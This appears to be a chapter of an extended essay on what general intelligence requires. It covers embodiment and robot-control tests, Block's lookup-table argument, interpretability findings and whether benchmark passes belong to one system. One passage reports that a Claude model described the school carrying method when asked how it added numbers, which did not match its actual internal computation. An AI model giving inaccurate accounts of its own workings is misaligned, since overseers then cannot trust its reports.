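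*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes the case for embodiment as well supported in cognitive science and developmental psychology, but more contested than the case for symbol grounding. It identifies a moderate version, in which bodily experience provides some mental structures that training on language alone cannot. This version is more plausible than the claim that minds need bodies, and it suggests where a language model might be weak, such as in judging distances or keeping track of its location.

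### Leaving physical tasks out of the definition

Goldfeder and colleagues object to Hassabis's definition, under which AGI can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". The word "cognitive" seems to exclude walking, so they don't see how the definition can claim to be general. The objection is even stronger against definitions based on doing most human jobs, because many jobs, such as cleaning, nursing and plumbing, require physical work.

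Hendrycks and colleagues left movement and touch out of their ten domains because they wanted to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". That is a sensible reason to ignore a weak motor, since a physical limitation doesn't make a system less intelligent, but a worse reason to ignore coordination. A robot that has excellent motors but can't coordinate them has a control problem, and in people the brain handles much of that control. The test battery even includes a small motor skill, the speed and accuracy with which a system moves a mouse pointer.

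*Physical AI* (2026) calls the more demanding goal "physical AGI". Such a system would solve unfamiliar real-world problems in many domains about as well as capable people, and would learn new skills without being redesigned for each task. Having two terms is useful because a system could be AGI without being physical AGI, but it doesn't settle which of the two people mean by "general intelligence".

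### Coffee and model cars

Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, suggested testing whether a machine could go into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee, which most adults could do. Any current chatbot can list the steps, but a robot in the kitchen would also have to guess which cupboard holds the mugs, work a machine it has never seen and stop pouring before the cup overflows. If the coffee jar were empty, the robot would have to notice and respond. A text test can include such a problem, but its description usually reveals what the robot would have had to notice for itself.

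The car test in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, Metaculus's stricter question, requires more precision but involves fewer surprises. The system must follow written instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or an equivalent. It has to match the diagrams to the parts, handle small pieces without breaking them and complete a long sequence of steps in which an early mistake may not show until much later. Developers can choose suitable robotic hands, so the test focuses on control instead of hardware.

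Both tests have weaknesses. Metaculus accepts a single successful demonstration, so a system could ruin many kits before it succeeded. A company could train a robot in thousands of kitchens until it made coffee almost anywhere and could do nothing else. The robot would pass Wozniak's test, but Chollet would reasonably ask how much of its success came from training. Giving it a surprise chore in the same kitchen would help show whether it could do more than it was trained to do.

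### Language models in charge of robots

The AI company Anthropic tested how well twelve language models, including its own Claude models, could control robots, most of them simulated (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026, *Claude plays robotics*). The robots included a robotic arm, a four-legged robot, a humanoid and simple toys such as a pendulum. The researchers varied how much of the work the model did itself. At the lowest level, it chose individual movements or forces. It could also write a program to control the robot, or train a controller by trial and error. At the highest level, it supervised a ready-made controller, for example by telling the four-legged robot to go forward or turn while the controller moved the legs.

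Controlling the legs directly would have required about 83 decisions a second, but the models made less than one every two seconds. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulation of the legged robots while a model chose its next move. They did not pause the arm, because it can wait for a decision without falling over.

| How the model controlled the robot | Simulated task | Result |
|---|---|---|
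| Moved the arm step by step | Kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove | The best model completed 5.5% |
| Moved the arm, with a cursor that gave distances | Ten of the kitchen tasks | Claude Mythos Preview rose from 6% to 32% |
| Wrote a program to control the legs | Balancing the four-legged robot | The best models kept it up for nearly two seconds |
| Used any method without a ready-made controller | Getting the humanoid up from the floor | No model succeeded |
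| Sent walking commands to a ready-made controller | Eleven navigation tasks | The best score was 54 out of 100 |

The models did much better when something else controlled the robot's joints. The four-legged robot could walk, but the models lacked the skill to make it walk, which matters for the decision to exclude motor skills from a definition. People don't consciously calculate the force in each muscle, so it seems reasonable to let a language model use a walking controller. Whether the model and controller then count as one system is a separate question.

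Even when the models didn't have to control the robot's walking, they often got lost. Giving a model the robot's heading in degrees improved its navigation more reliably than extra visual aids did. After a few practice runs, models could plan a route through an L-shaped corridor in advance, but the two models tested on a harder course failed every time, even after twenty practice runs. On a real four-legged robot, no model managed a lap of the office corridors. One saw its target reflected in a glass door and charged at the door until somebody stopped it. These are failures of spatial memory and judgement more than of movement, so a good test of the mind should detect them even if it excludes motor skills.

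Berman and colleagues also paired the language models with MolmoAct, a model trained specifically to turn camera images and instructions into robot arm movements. On familiar kitchen tasks, MolmoAct did worse under every language model's supervision than it did alone, often because the language model overruled its good suggestions. But on three unfamiliar tasks set in the same kitchen scenes, MolmoAct could not complete any alone, while Mythos Preview completed a significant share by supervising it.

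The composite score across the study rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview, although these were general models with no robotics training. This is evidence against the view that training without a body teaches nothing about physical action. The low scores at direct control still fit Moravec's observation well, since language models were solving long-standing problems in mathematics the same year. The tests predate GPT-6 Astra, so they probably understate what the best models can now do.

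### Paralysis, aliens and brains in vats

The most common reply to this argument is that people with severe paralysis do not lack general intelligence. As Johnson recounts, Chen and colleagues point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. His case shows that a mind can be intelligent without working bodily skills. It is much weaker evidence about how minds develop, because Hawking spent his childhood walking, writing and picking things up.

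People with severe paralysis from birth are a better case. Some grow up with ordinary or exceptional intelligence, which shows that a mind can develop with very little movement, though most of them can still see, hear and feel. Harnad anticipated a similar objection about blind people. He answered that researchers should explain the normal case before the exceptions, and he doubted that a mind would survive the loss of every sense. The advice about research doesn't really answer the objection. His doubt may be right, but it supports a need for senses more than a need to move around.

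Paralysis also shows that an individual can have general intelligence without being able to do every physical task. But a paralysed person is an imperfect comparison for a language model, because the person's body can't carry out instructions, whereas the models in Anthropic's study gave the wrong instructions to bodies that worked. Someone who defines AGI by the range of human work can therefore require physical tasks without implying that Hawking lacked general intelligence.

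Chen and colleagues also argue that people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. Both examples count against the view that intelligence requires bodily skill. They don't show that a mind can develop without a body, since the alien presumably evolved in a physical environment and the brain presumably developed in a body.

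It also does not deal with missing tasks. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, points out that the examples establish intelligence, while Chen and colleagues need to establish general intelligence. Conner also finds their charge of bias in favour of humans unfair, because no serious expert seems to insist on a human body and many people attribute intelligence to molluscs.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* answers the complaint about missing tasks more directly. It treats physical ability as making a system more general, but not as a requirement for AGI. This seems the most reasonable position if generality comes in degrees, since a system that can write a report and unload a dishwasher is more general than one that can only write the report. The paper leaves open how much else a system must do to make up for having no physical skills. It also doesn't address whether a system needs a body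 to learn enough to qualify. If it does, every AGI would need a body even though no test required one.

The company's newer framework partly brings movement back. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten faculties, including "generation", the ability to produce outputs, which covers motor movements as well as speech, text and computer control. They warn that a system with a serious weakness in any faculty will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. But they leave open how to combine the tasks within a faculty, so a system that writes fluently could score well on generation even if it can't pick up a spoon.

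The claim that minds can develop only through bodies holds up better against these replies than the other two, because it is a prediction about what engineers can build. A language model that had never trained on robots but could control an unfamiliar one well enough to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would come close to refuting it.

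## The case that how a system reaches its answers matters

Every test described so far, on a screen or with a robot, judges a system by what it does. Some philosophers and scientists think that can't be enough, because two systems could give the same answers while only one of them was intelligent. In the classic argument, from 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass any conversation test of a fixed length without having any intelligence.

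### A machine that looks up its replies

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* starts from a generous version of Turing's idea, that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. Block then imagines a large, well-funded team writing down every possible hour-long typed conversation between two parties in which one side always makes sense. To keep that side in character, the team might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

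The machine stores this list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its next line. When the judge answers, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on until the hour is up. It always has a sensible reply, so it meets the definition, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of the pun. Block compares it to a man who looks brilliant at chess because he plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other.

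Block thinks a machine built with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence rather than merely display its makers', just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child however much the parents did to produce it. He also doesn't require a machine to work like a brain. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds process information quite differently from ours, and says that denying they were intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism". He concludes only that at least one way of producing sensible answers doesn't count as intelligent. So showing that language models work differently from people is not enough to put them in the same class as his machine.

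Philosophers now call the machine "Blockhead", a name that *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) includes in its glossary. One published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. Any such reply is difficult to defend because Block stipulates that everything the machine types makes sense. The machine runs out of replies when the hour ends, but Block answers that people can't talk forever either.

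### Why no real system works this way

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table with a reply to every possible message of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, would need 50,000¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those messages would be gibberish, but the table would cover only one exchange. Block's rough estimate for a whole hour, excluding gibberish, is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

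Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation such a machine could keep up. Shieber assumed that ordinary speech carries about 17 bits of information a second, so every extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by roughly 100,000. The longest test the machine could pass is then:

T = log₂(number of bits it can store) / 17 bits per second

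Even if the store filled the universe and held one bit in each Planck volume, an extremely small unit of space, the machine would run out of replies after about 37 seconds. A universe ten times as wide would add only 0.6 seconds. Accounting for the time signals take to cross the store lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A store with a one-mile radius and a more realistic density would last less than six seconds.

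Block anticipated this kind of objection. He replied that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, even if nobody could build it, because he was attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. That reply works because, if intelligence simply were the capacity to converse sensibly, nobody could coherently describe, as Block did, a machine with that capacity and no intelligence. So behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence.

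Block was less convincing when he suggested that a variant might be feasible, for example by limiting the conversation to 850 basic words. Shieber already assumes that English is very predictable, so a smaller vocabulary wouldn't let the table cover much longer conversations. Block also proposed combining a smaller table with conversational tricks like ELIZA's, which could well fool an inattentive judge. But a system that can hold a five-minute conversation on any subject the judge chooses must be doing something other than retrieving stored conversations.

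Maudlin thinks the size of the table doesn't matter. In his comments on Daily Nous, he adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being bigger than the visible universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. We know the table is unintelligent because we know it only retrieves what people put there, and someone would have to show that a language model does much the same.

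*Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates this with multiplication. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't include 13 × 12, but someone who knows how to multiply can work it out. A language model that answers questions nobody has asked before is clearly not a plain table of questions and answers. It might still rely on many smaller memorised pieces, which would work on familiar problems and fail on others.

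In another thought experiment, published by the philosopher John Searle in 1980, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses an English rule book to answer written questions in Chinese. People outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the person inside doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Critics reply that the person is only one part of the system and that the whole room might understand. The argument concerns understanding rather than generality. Searle allows that the room could converse as well as a native speaker, so even if he is right, a system could handle every subject people discuss without understanding any of them.

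### Similar answers for different reasons

The modern version of Block's argument looks for evidence about real machines instead of imagining one. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, expands their 2026 reply in *Nature* to Chen and colleagues. They argue that psychologists learned long ago not to assume that the same behaviour comes from the same abilities.

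In 1964, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland published an experiment in which pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then do the same with photographs they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who use this as their classic example, say it does not imply abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond what the birds had trained on. That seems right, though the pigeons had certainly learned more than a list of photographs. To find out how much more, researchers would have to give them different tasks involving people. The example therefore shows that a narrow test supports only a narrow conclusion, which most defenders of long and varied test batteries would readily accept.

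The newer evidence comes from *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), a study of how language models judge news sources. In an early version of the study, the researchers gave three models text from the homepages of 2,302 English-language news sites and asked them to say whether each site was reliable, identify its political leaning and supply keywords that explained the verdict. They compared the results with ratings from NewsGuard, whose experts assess sites against fixed criteria such as editorial standards and corrections policies.

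The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones, especially those on the political right, and GPT-4o mini rated a third of all the reliable sites unreliable. Of the sites that a second rating service placed in its middle category for credibility, GPT-4o mini rated 75% unreliable and Llama 3.1 rated 66% unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them almost evenly. The models' keywords for unreliable sites included "sensationalism" and "conspiracy", which suggested that they were responding to recognisable kinds of wording.

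The published version, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), covered six models and added human evaluators who followed the same structured procedure. Models often matched the experts' verdicts. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues report that when the evidence was mixed, people often lowered their confidence or declined to give a firm verdict, while models tended to give confident ones even when the input flagged the uncertainty. The researchers call this "epistemia", meaning that plausible wording replaces checking whether something is true.

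This is a good reason not to let a chatbot rate newspapers unsupervised, but it is weaker evidence about what happens inside the models. The abstract of the published study says only that models "may rely on lexical associations". One of the researchers made a much stronger claim in Scientific American, writing that models match human responses "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning". But the researchers did not look inside a model. The keywords and the misplaced confidence were both part of the models' output, so the difference between people and models was a difference in behaviour. The researchers found it because they recorded more than the final verdict.

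The early comparison was also a little unfair to the models. A homepage doesn't usually show how a newspaper handles corrections, so anyone who had only the homepage would have to rely on its tone. It is fairer to compare models with people who follow the same procedure. Even then, the results apply only to the models tested, and the three in the early version included small, cheap ones that newer systems have long since overtaken.

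*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) lists seven ways human and machine judgment differ: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition and value. Block's Martians might differ from us in several of these and still be intelligent. Poor causal reasoning or metacognition would be more damaging, because a system that can't distinguish causes from coincidences, or reliable answers from guesses, will probably go wrong in unfamiliar situations.

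Quattrociocchi and colleagues' account of AI in mathematics is out of date. They played down AI solutions to open problems as a rapid search through existing techniques, partly because some of the problems had been obscure. That was fair for some early results, but AI has since solved famous problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Recombining known techniques is also a large part of what human mathematicians do.

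### What researchers have found inside models

A better experiment would use a subject whose underlying rule is already known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) chose planetary motion. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found geometric patterns that predicted orbits very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained these patterns with a law of gravity, which also applied to problems the patterns didn't cover. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model that could predict like Kepler would also have learned something like Newton's law.

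They trained a fairly small model, with 109 million adjustable parameters, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error at all). They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force acting on each planet. Newton's law says that this force is proportional to the two masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance:

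F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The model's force predictions were poor, although a model that had learned Newton's law while predicting orbits should have needed few examples to get the forces right. The researchers ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers on the model's predictions for five samples of solar systems. It returned five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three didn't include distance. The program recovered Newton's law every time when the researchers applied it to a comparison system that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities.

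That comparison gave the second system an advantage, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the first model had little chance of working out the masses from positions alone. This doesn't explain why distance was missing from the formulas, since the model did have the positions. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can predict almost perfectly without a usable grasp of the underlying law. But the model was small and trained only on orbits, so the experiment can't establish that a large language model has the same weakness.

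Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always chose legal ones. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, yet the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The model had apparently tracked little more of the board than it needed to choose its next move. The researchers also cite two studies of the computations inside models, one on Othello and one on mathematics, which both found a "bag of heuristics" instead of a coherent picture of the problem.

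Other research has found more organised processes. In a discussion on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one commenter says that language models only interpolate, filling gaps between examples they have already seen. Another replies that inputs vary in so many ways at once that almost any new input lies outside the range of the training examples, so the word "interpolate" explains very little. The second commenter points to "induction heads", small mechanisms in these models that find an earlier appearance of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. This works even for patterns that first appear in the user's message, which a stored table of answers could not handle.

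There is also evidence that models reason in steps. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They identified internal activity that represented Texas and helped produce the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is much better evidence of an intermediate step than a plausible explanation from the model would have been.

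The same research gives good reason to distrust such explanations. When the model added two numbers, one internal path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When researchers asked how it had done the sum, its reply described the school method of carrying the one. People often describe their own thinking inaccurately too, but researchers can't rely on a model's own account to learn how it works.

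The notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote while playing ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games are less direct evidence. Astra recorded rules, plans and positions in a compact shorthand. ARC Prize quotes one note that gives the turn number and the player's coordinates, followed by "empty, facing west". In a separate setup that let Astra write and run code, it built a maze solver for one game, then added rules for combat and for moving guards, along with a program that checked its predictions against what happened. The orbit model, by contrast, predicted accurately without any consistent rule.

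These notes are also output, so they might not reflect how the model chose its moves. But under the standard test conditions, the notes were all Astra could carry forward from its earlier thinking, so it had to use them to remember any of it. That makes them more informative than an explanation written afterwards. Someone could test how much Astra relied on a note by changing it and seeing whether the next move changed to match.

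### Whether we need to look inside at all

Chen and colleagues reply that nobody inspects a brain before deciding that a new coworker is intelligent. They apply the same standard to the charge that language models have no internal picture of the world, or "world model". According to a comment on Daily Nous, they think a system has one if it can predict how things would turn out under different conditions.

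The orbit model shows why that standard is too loose. It could predict where the planets would go in a solar system it had never seen, but it couldn't work out the forces on them. Both are questions about different circumstances, so whether the model had a world model by this definition depends on which questions someone asks.

The counter-reply is that a shared biology lets us assume a colleague solved a problem more or less as we would, as Maudlin's comparison with fake apples illustrates. Maudlin makes an exception for intelligent aliens, even ones made of silicon, because they would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. This exception makes it hard to treat human biology as a requirement for intelligence. Shared biology is better understood as background evidence that lets us infer a lot from a little, and we don't have that evidence for language models.

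It is harder to say how much extra evidence a machine should need. Vannacci wants behaviour that the machine's known mechanism can't fully explain, but no computer program could meet that condition. Block more reasonably asks whether the process is of a kind that merely repeats someone else's intelligence, and research on the inside of models can help answer that. So far, language models seem to use a mixture of general procedures and shortcuts, as people do, though we don't know the proportions in models or in people.

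### When the process makes a practical difference

How a system reaches its answers matters when someone wants to use it on cases that the tests didn't cover. If a test only covers products up to 12 × 12, a multiplication table and a system that can multiply might both get every answer right, but only the system that can multiply will get 13 × 12. For some jobs this difference doesn't matter. Someone who never needs to go past 12 × 12 can use the table, which makes fewer mistakes than most people.

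Vafa and colleagues found this pattern in Othello. They repeatedly gave a model a few new examples and examined how it extended them to other cases. Models whose guesses better reflected the state of the board were also better at learning new tasks based on it, such as saying which player had more pieces. The method was meant to reveal what a model had learned about the world, but it relied entirely on the model's behaviour on unfamiliar problems.

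Removing something a system should need is another way to learn how it reaches its answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a study of medical AI in which models remained accurate when key inputs were missing. Most patients would worry if a doctor gave the right diagnosis without looking at the scan. The models must have been using some other clue, which another hospital's cases may not contain.

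*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* argues that studies of AI performance almost never go beyond accuracy. Researchers rarely check whether a system gives the same answer twice, copes with harmless changes to the question or does well on other tests of the same ability, and they rarely investigate how it solves the problems. Only investigating how it solves them might require looking inside the system. Looking inside will be most useful where outside testing is hardest, as with a rare emergency that testers can't stage or a range of situations so large that they can try only a few. Legg's proposed test for minimal AGI already lets testers look inside.

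## When several passes belong to one system

A list of passed tests is evidence of general intelligence only if one system passed them all. Metaculus requires a "unified" system, which excludes four specialist programs packaged together. But "one system" could still mean a learning method, a trained network, a product with several models inside, or a model with its memory and tools. Some of the best-known results in AI count under one of these meanings but not another.

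### One method, trained again for each game

DeepMind's Agent57, which beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, is the clearest case of a single learning method passing many tests. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) had it practise 32 ways of playing each game, from exploring for its own sake to simply collecting points, and a controller gave more practice to whichever scored best.

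However, Agent57 needed a separate training run for each game. MIT Technology Review pointed out that it can learn 57 games but not all at once, and that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, had the same limitation. The result is more like 57 players with the same design, each trained on a different game, than one versatile player.

When DeepMind (2020) announced Agent57, it wrote that an agent counts as intelligent if it does well enough on a wide enough range of tasks. Agent57 arguably meets that standard if "agent" means the method, but not if it means anything training produces, because each trained network could play only one game.

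A learning method can still count as general. If one could master any new task in an afternoon, few people would care that it stored the results in separate networks. Agent57 learned much more slowly. It passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames per game, or about two and a half years of continuous play, but *Skiing* took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years. Learning one game also didn't help it with the next.

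### One network for 604 tasks

DeepMind trained one network, Gato, to do hundreds of tasks with the same weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what a network has learned. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) reports that Gato could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind converted words, images, button presses and joint movements into one kind of numbered token, then trained the network to predict the next token, as a language model does. The input determined whether Gato produced a word or moved the arm.

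It had about 1.2 billion weights, which was small even then. Reed and colleagues kept it small so it could run fast enough to control the robot, which needed an action 20 times a second.

Gato trained on 604 control tasks, mostly by imitating specialist programs that had each learned one of them. It scored over 50% on more than 450 tasks, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the specialist's score. It reached the human average on 23 Atari games. A network of the same size that trained only on Atari did so on 44, so training on other tasks as well made Gato worse at Atari. Gato's conversation was often shallow or wrong, and its captions could be odd. It described one picture as a man biting a kite on a construction site, and then as a truck with a kite painted on the back.

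Gato easily met the single-network condition, yet few people called it generally intelligent. One reason is that nearly all the tasks it passed were ones it had trained for. Putting the skills of hundreds of specialist systems into one network is an achievement, but it doesn't show that the network can do anything those systems couldn't.

Reed and colleagues tested this by leaving four tasks out of the training data. They then fine-tuned the network (trained it further) on a limited number of demonstrations of each task. They used a version with 364 million weights to reduce the computation needed.

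| Held-out task | Did the earlier training help? |
|---|---|
| Swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart | Yes, and training on every kind of data helped most |
| Assembling an object with a simulated robot arm | Yes, with a smaller advantage from the full range of data |
| Collecting apples in the right order in a 3D maze | Yes, but data from similar mazes was enough |
| Atari *Boxing* | No, an untrained network learned it better |

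The full-sized Gato did better on a new robot task. Its training data showed the arm stacking only red blocks on blue ones, but after 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded at that 60% of the time. A network trained on those demonstrations alone succeeded once in 200 attempts. Gato's earlier training did transfer, though to a very similar task.

Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so engineers who fine-tune one copy for *Boxing* and another for the pole end up with two networks. Gato then starts to look like Agent57 with a better starting point. The same is true of a successor, *RoboCat* (2023). A single set of weights handled 141 variations of its training tasks on several kinds of robot, but the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy for each variation of the new tasks.

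The dispute over Gato was mostly about what it still lacked. Nando de Freitas, a senior researcher on the project, wrote on Twitter that "the game is over" and that the remaining problems were matters of scale, such as making the models bigger and faster and giving them better memory. Marcus replied that bigger versions of such systems would still be unreliable. Both were partly right. Scale and memory turned out to matter a great deal, but the models that became broadly useful were language models, and they still make strange mistakes.

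The biggest change since then is that a model can take on a new task without any change to its weights. Reed and colleagues had wanted Gato to learn from a demonstration in its input, but it could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, too few for a useful demonstration. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 allowed 175,000 tokens. GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games as it played them, with the same weights it uses to write software. Later language models are therefore much stronger candidates than Gato for being one system in this sense, although most can't drive a robot arm directly in real time, as Gato could.

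### One product with several models inside

Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at 57% across their ten domains, testing it in "Auto" mode, in which ChatGPT decides whether a fast model or a slower, more careful one should answer. Different models may therefore have earned the full marks for mathematics and the three points for speed. This hardly matters to a customer, who gets an answer either way, but it matters more to someone who wants to know whether any one model has all these abilities.

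How much is lost depends on what the product chooses between. Two general models of different sizes can both attempt almost any request, so a wrong choice usually means a worse or slower answer. A product that chooses between a chess program, a translator and a calculator can only play chess, translate and do arithmetic.

Requests that need two abilities at once show the difference. A user might ask the product to play a chess move and then explain why it was better than the obvious alternative. If a separate chess program chose the move, the language model might have to invent a reason.

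### One model with its memory and tools

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much can depend on the harness. With the standard harness, Astra kept only its visible notes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning and summarised long histories. ARC Prize ran both at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

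| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

With the adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference, and even the worst run beat the best standard run and cost less. With the standard harness, Astra did worse at low effort than with no reasoning at all, possibly because a model with no private reasoning works through the problem in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

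A simpler experiment shows why forgetting can be damaging. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested whether GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, could choose among ten options using a fact it had seen many steps earlier. The model was always right when it had its full history. When the harness dropped the older steps, the model was right in all 200 cases where it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 of 200 where it couldn't, which is about as good as guessing.

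Lencevicius also tried to find out which part of the adapter helps most, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games. The average score was 9 with the standard harness and 72 with the adapter. Summarising old moves instead of deleting them was enough to reach 63, even without preserving any hidden reasoning. These figures are rough, since two runs of the same game under the same conditions scored 58 and 18, but they suggest that ordinary record-keeping accounts for much of the gap.

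ARC Prize reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, accurately gives the score as 99.9% but doesn't specify which harness produced it.

There is a good case for counting memory as part of the system, since we wouldn't test a person's ability to learn a game by erasing their thoughts after every move. OpenAI argues that it trains and sells its models to keep their reasoning, so a harness that discards it tests a setup nobody uses. With those memory features, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The adapter adds no knowledge of the games, because it preserves only what comes from the game or the model.

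One argument against allowing companies' own features in a test is that they differ, which makes scores harder to compare. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and cost. He would allow general features that are available to any customer and weren't developed for the test, but not a harness that was built to solve the test or contains knowledge of its format.

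Tools raise a harder problem, because they can do part of a test for the model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a near-perfect score for Claude Opus 5, whose official score was about 30%. The two scores are only roughly comparable, since Strands used the 25 public games and official scores come from private ones. Strands' harness let the model search a log of the game and write and run its own programs, and the model wrote 734 of them. Strands calls this the same minimal harness its customers use, but it also gave the model the board as a text file and a template for listing moves. Those additions probably break Chollet's rule about format.

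ARC Prize treats scores from a similar setup as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because its human players couldn't run code. That is fair for a comparison with people. But like an accountant with a spreadsheet, the model and its tools could still count as one system.

Whether a pass counts as the system's own depends mostly on who did the work for that particular task. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a harness should give the model exactly the context it needs at each step. The ability is the model's own if it chooses that context itself, by writing notes or a maze solver during the test, but partly an engineer's if an engineer chooses it separately for every test. Memory and general tools can therefore count as part of the system if they stay the same across tests and the claim names the whole combination, as in "Astra with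 OpenAI's memory features scored 99.9%."

### Passes by different models from one company

People often mistakenly treat tests passed by a company's different AI models as if one system had passed them all. A school can win prizes for mathematics, French and swimming without having a pupil who is good at all three. An example of this mistake is the popular tally that credited GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 with one Metaculus test each.

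The release of Astra again made it tempting to credit one system with the results of several. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither defined the term. AGI Society responded with a report comparing Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. It lists Astra's results as "Prior GPT evidence", meaning evidence from earlier models, for both the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't account for. AGI Society itself warns in the report that abilities shown by several systems are not necessarily Astra's.

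It is sometimes reasonable to assume that a later model can do what an earlier one did. Astra scored 97.6% on a set of research-level mathematics problems, so hardly anyone would insist that it take the SAT. Conversation is different, because companies train newer models to be helpful assistants, which can make them worse at passing as human. In a Hacker News discussion, the user intenex was ready to call Astra AGI, but another person thought GPT-4.5 had been better to talk to than its successors. That is only one person's taste, but it shows why someone should repeat the test on newer models.

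The Navier–Stokes proof is a more important example. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), agents running an unreleased model found the proof in about 88 hours. Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Translating a long proof into Lean is impressive, but it is a different ability from finding one. Listing the discovery among Astra's passes would combine results from different systems into one that nobody has tested.

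The computer check settles the mathematics, but not the million-dollar prize. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, noted in mid-September that the proof was not yet an accepted prize solution, and the prize's rules require a wait of two years after publication. Credit is also disputed. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had spent almost a year on related problems using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their sessions. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not looked at the pair's private data. It said it could not rule out that anonymised data derived from their use had helped improve its models, though there is no evidence that it did.

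### General ability spread across many agents

A group of agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and some researchers think general intelligence may first appear in a group too. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this "patchwork AGI". No single agent would be generally intelligent, but together they could do everything that people routinely do.

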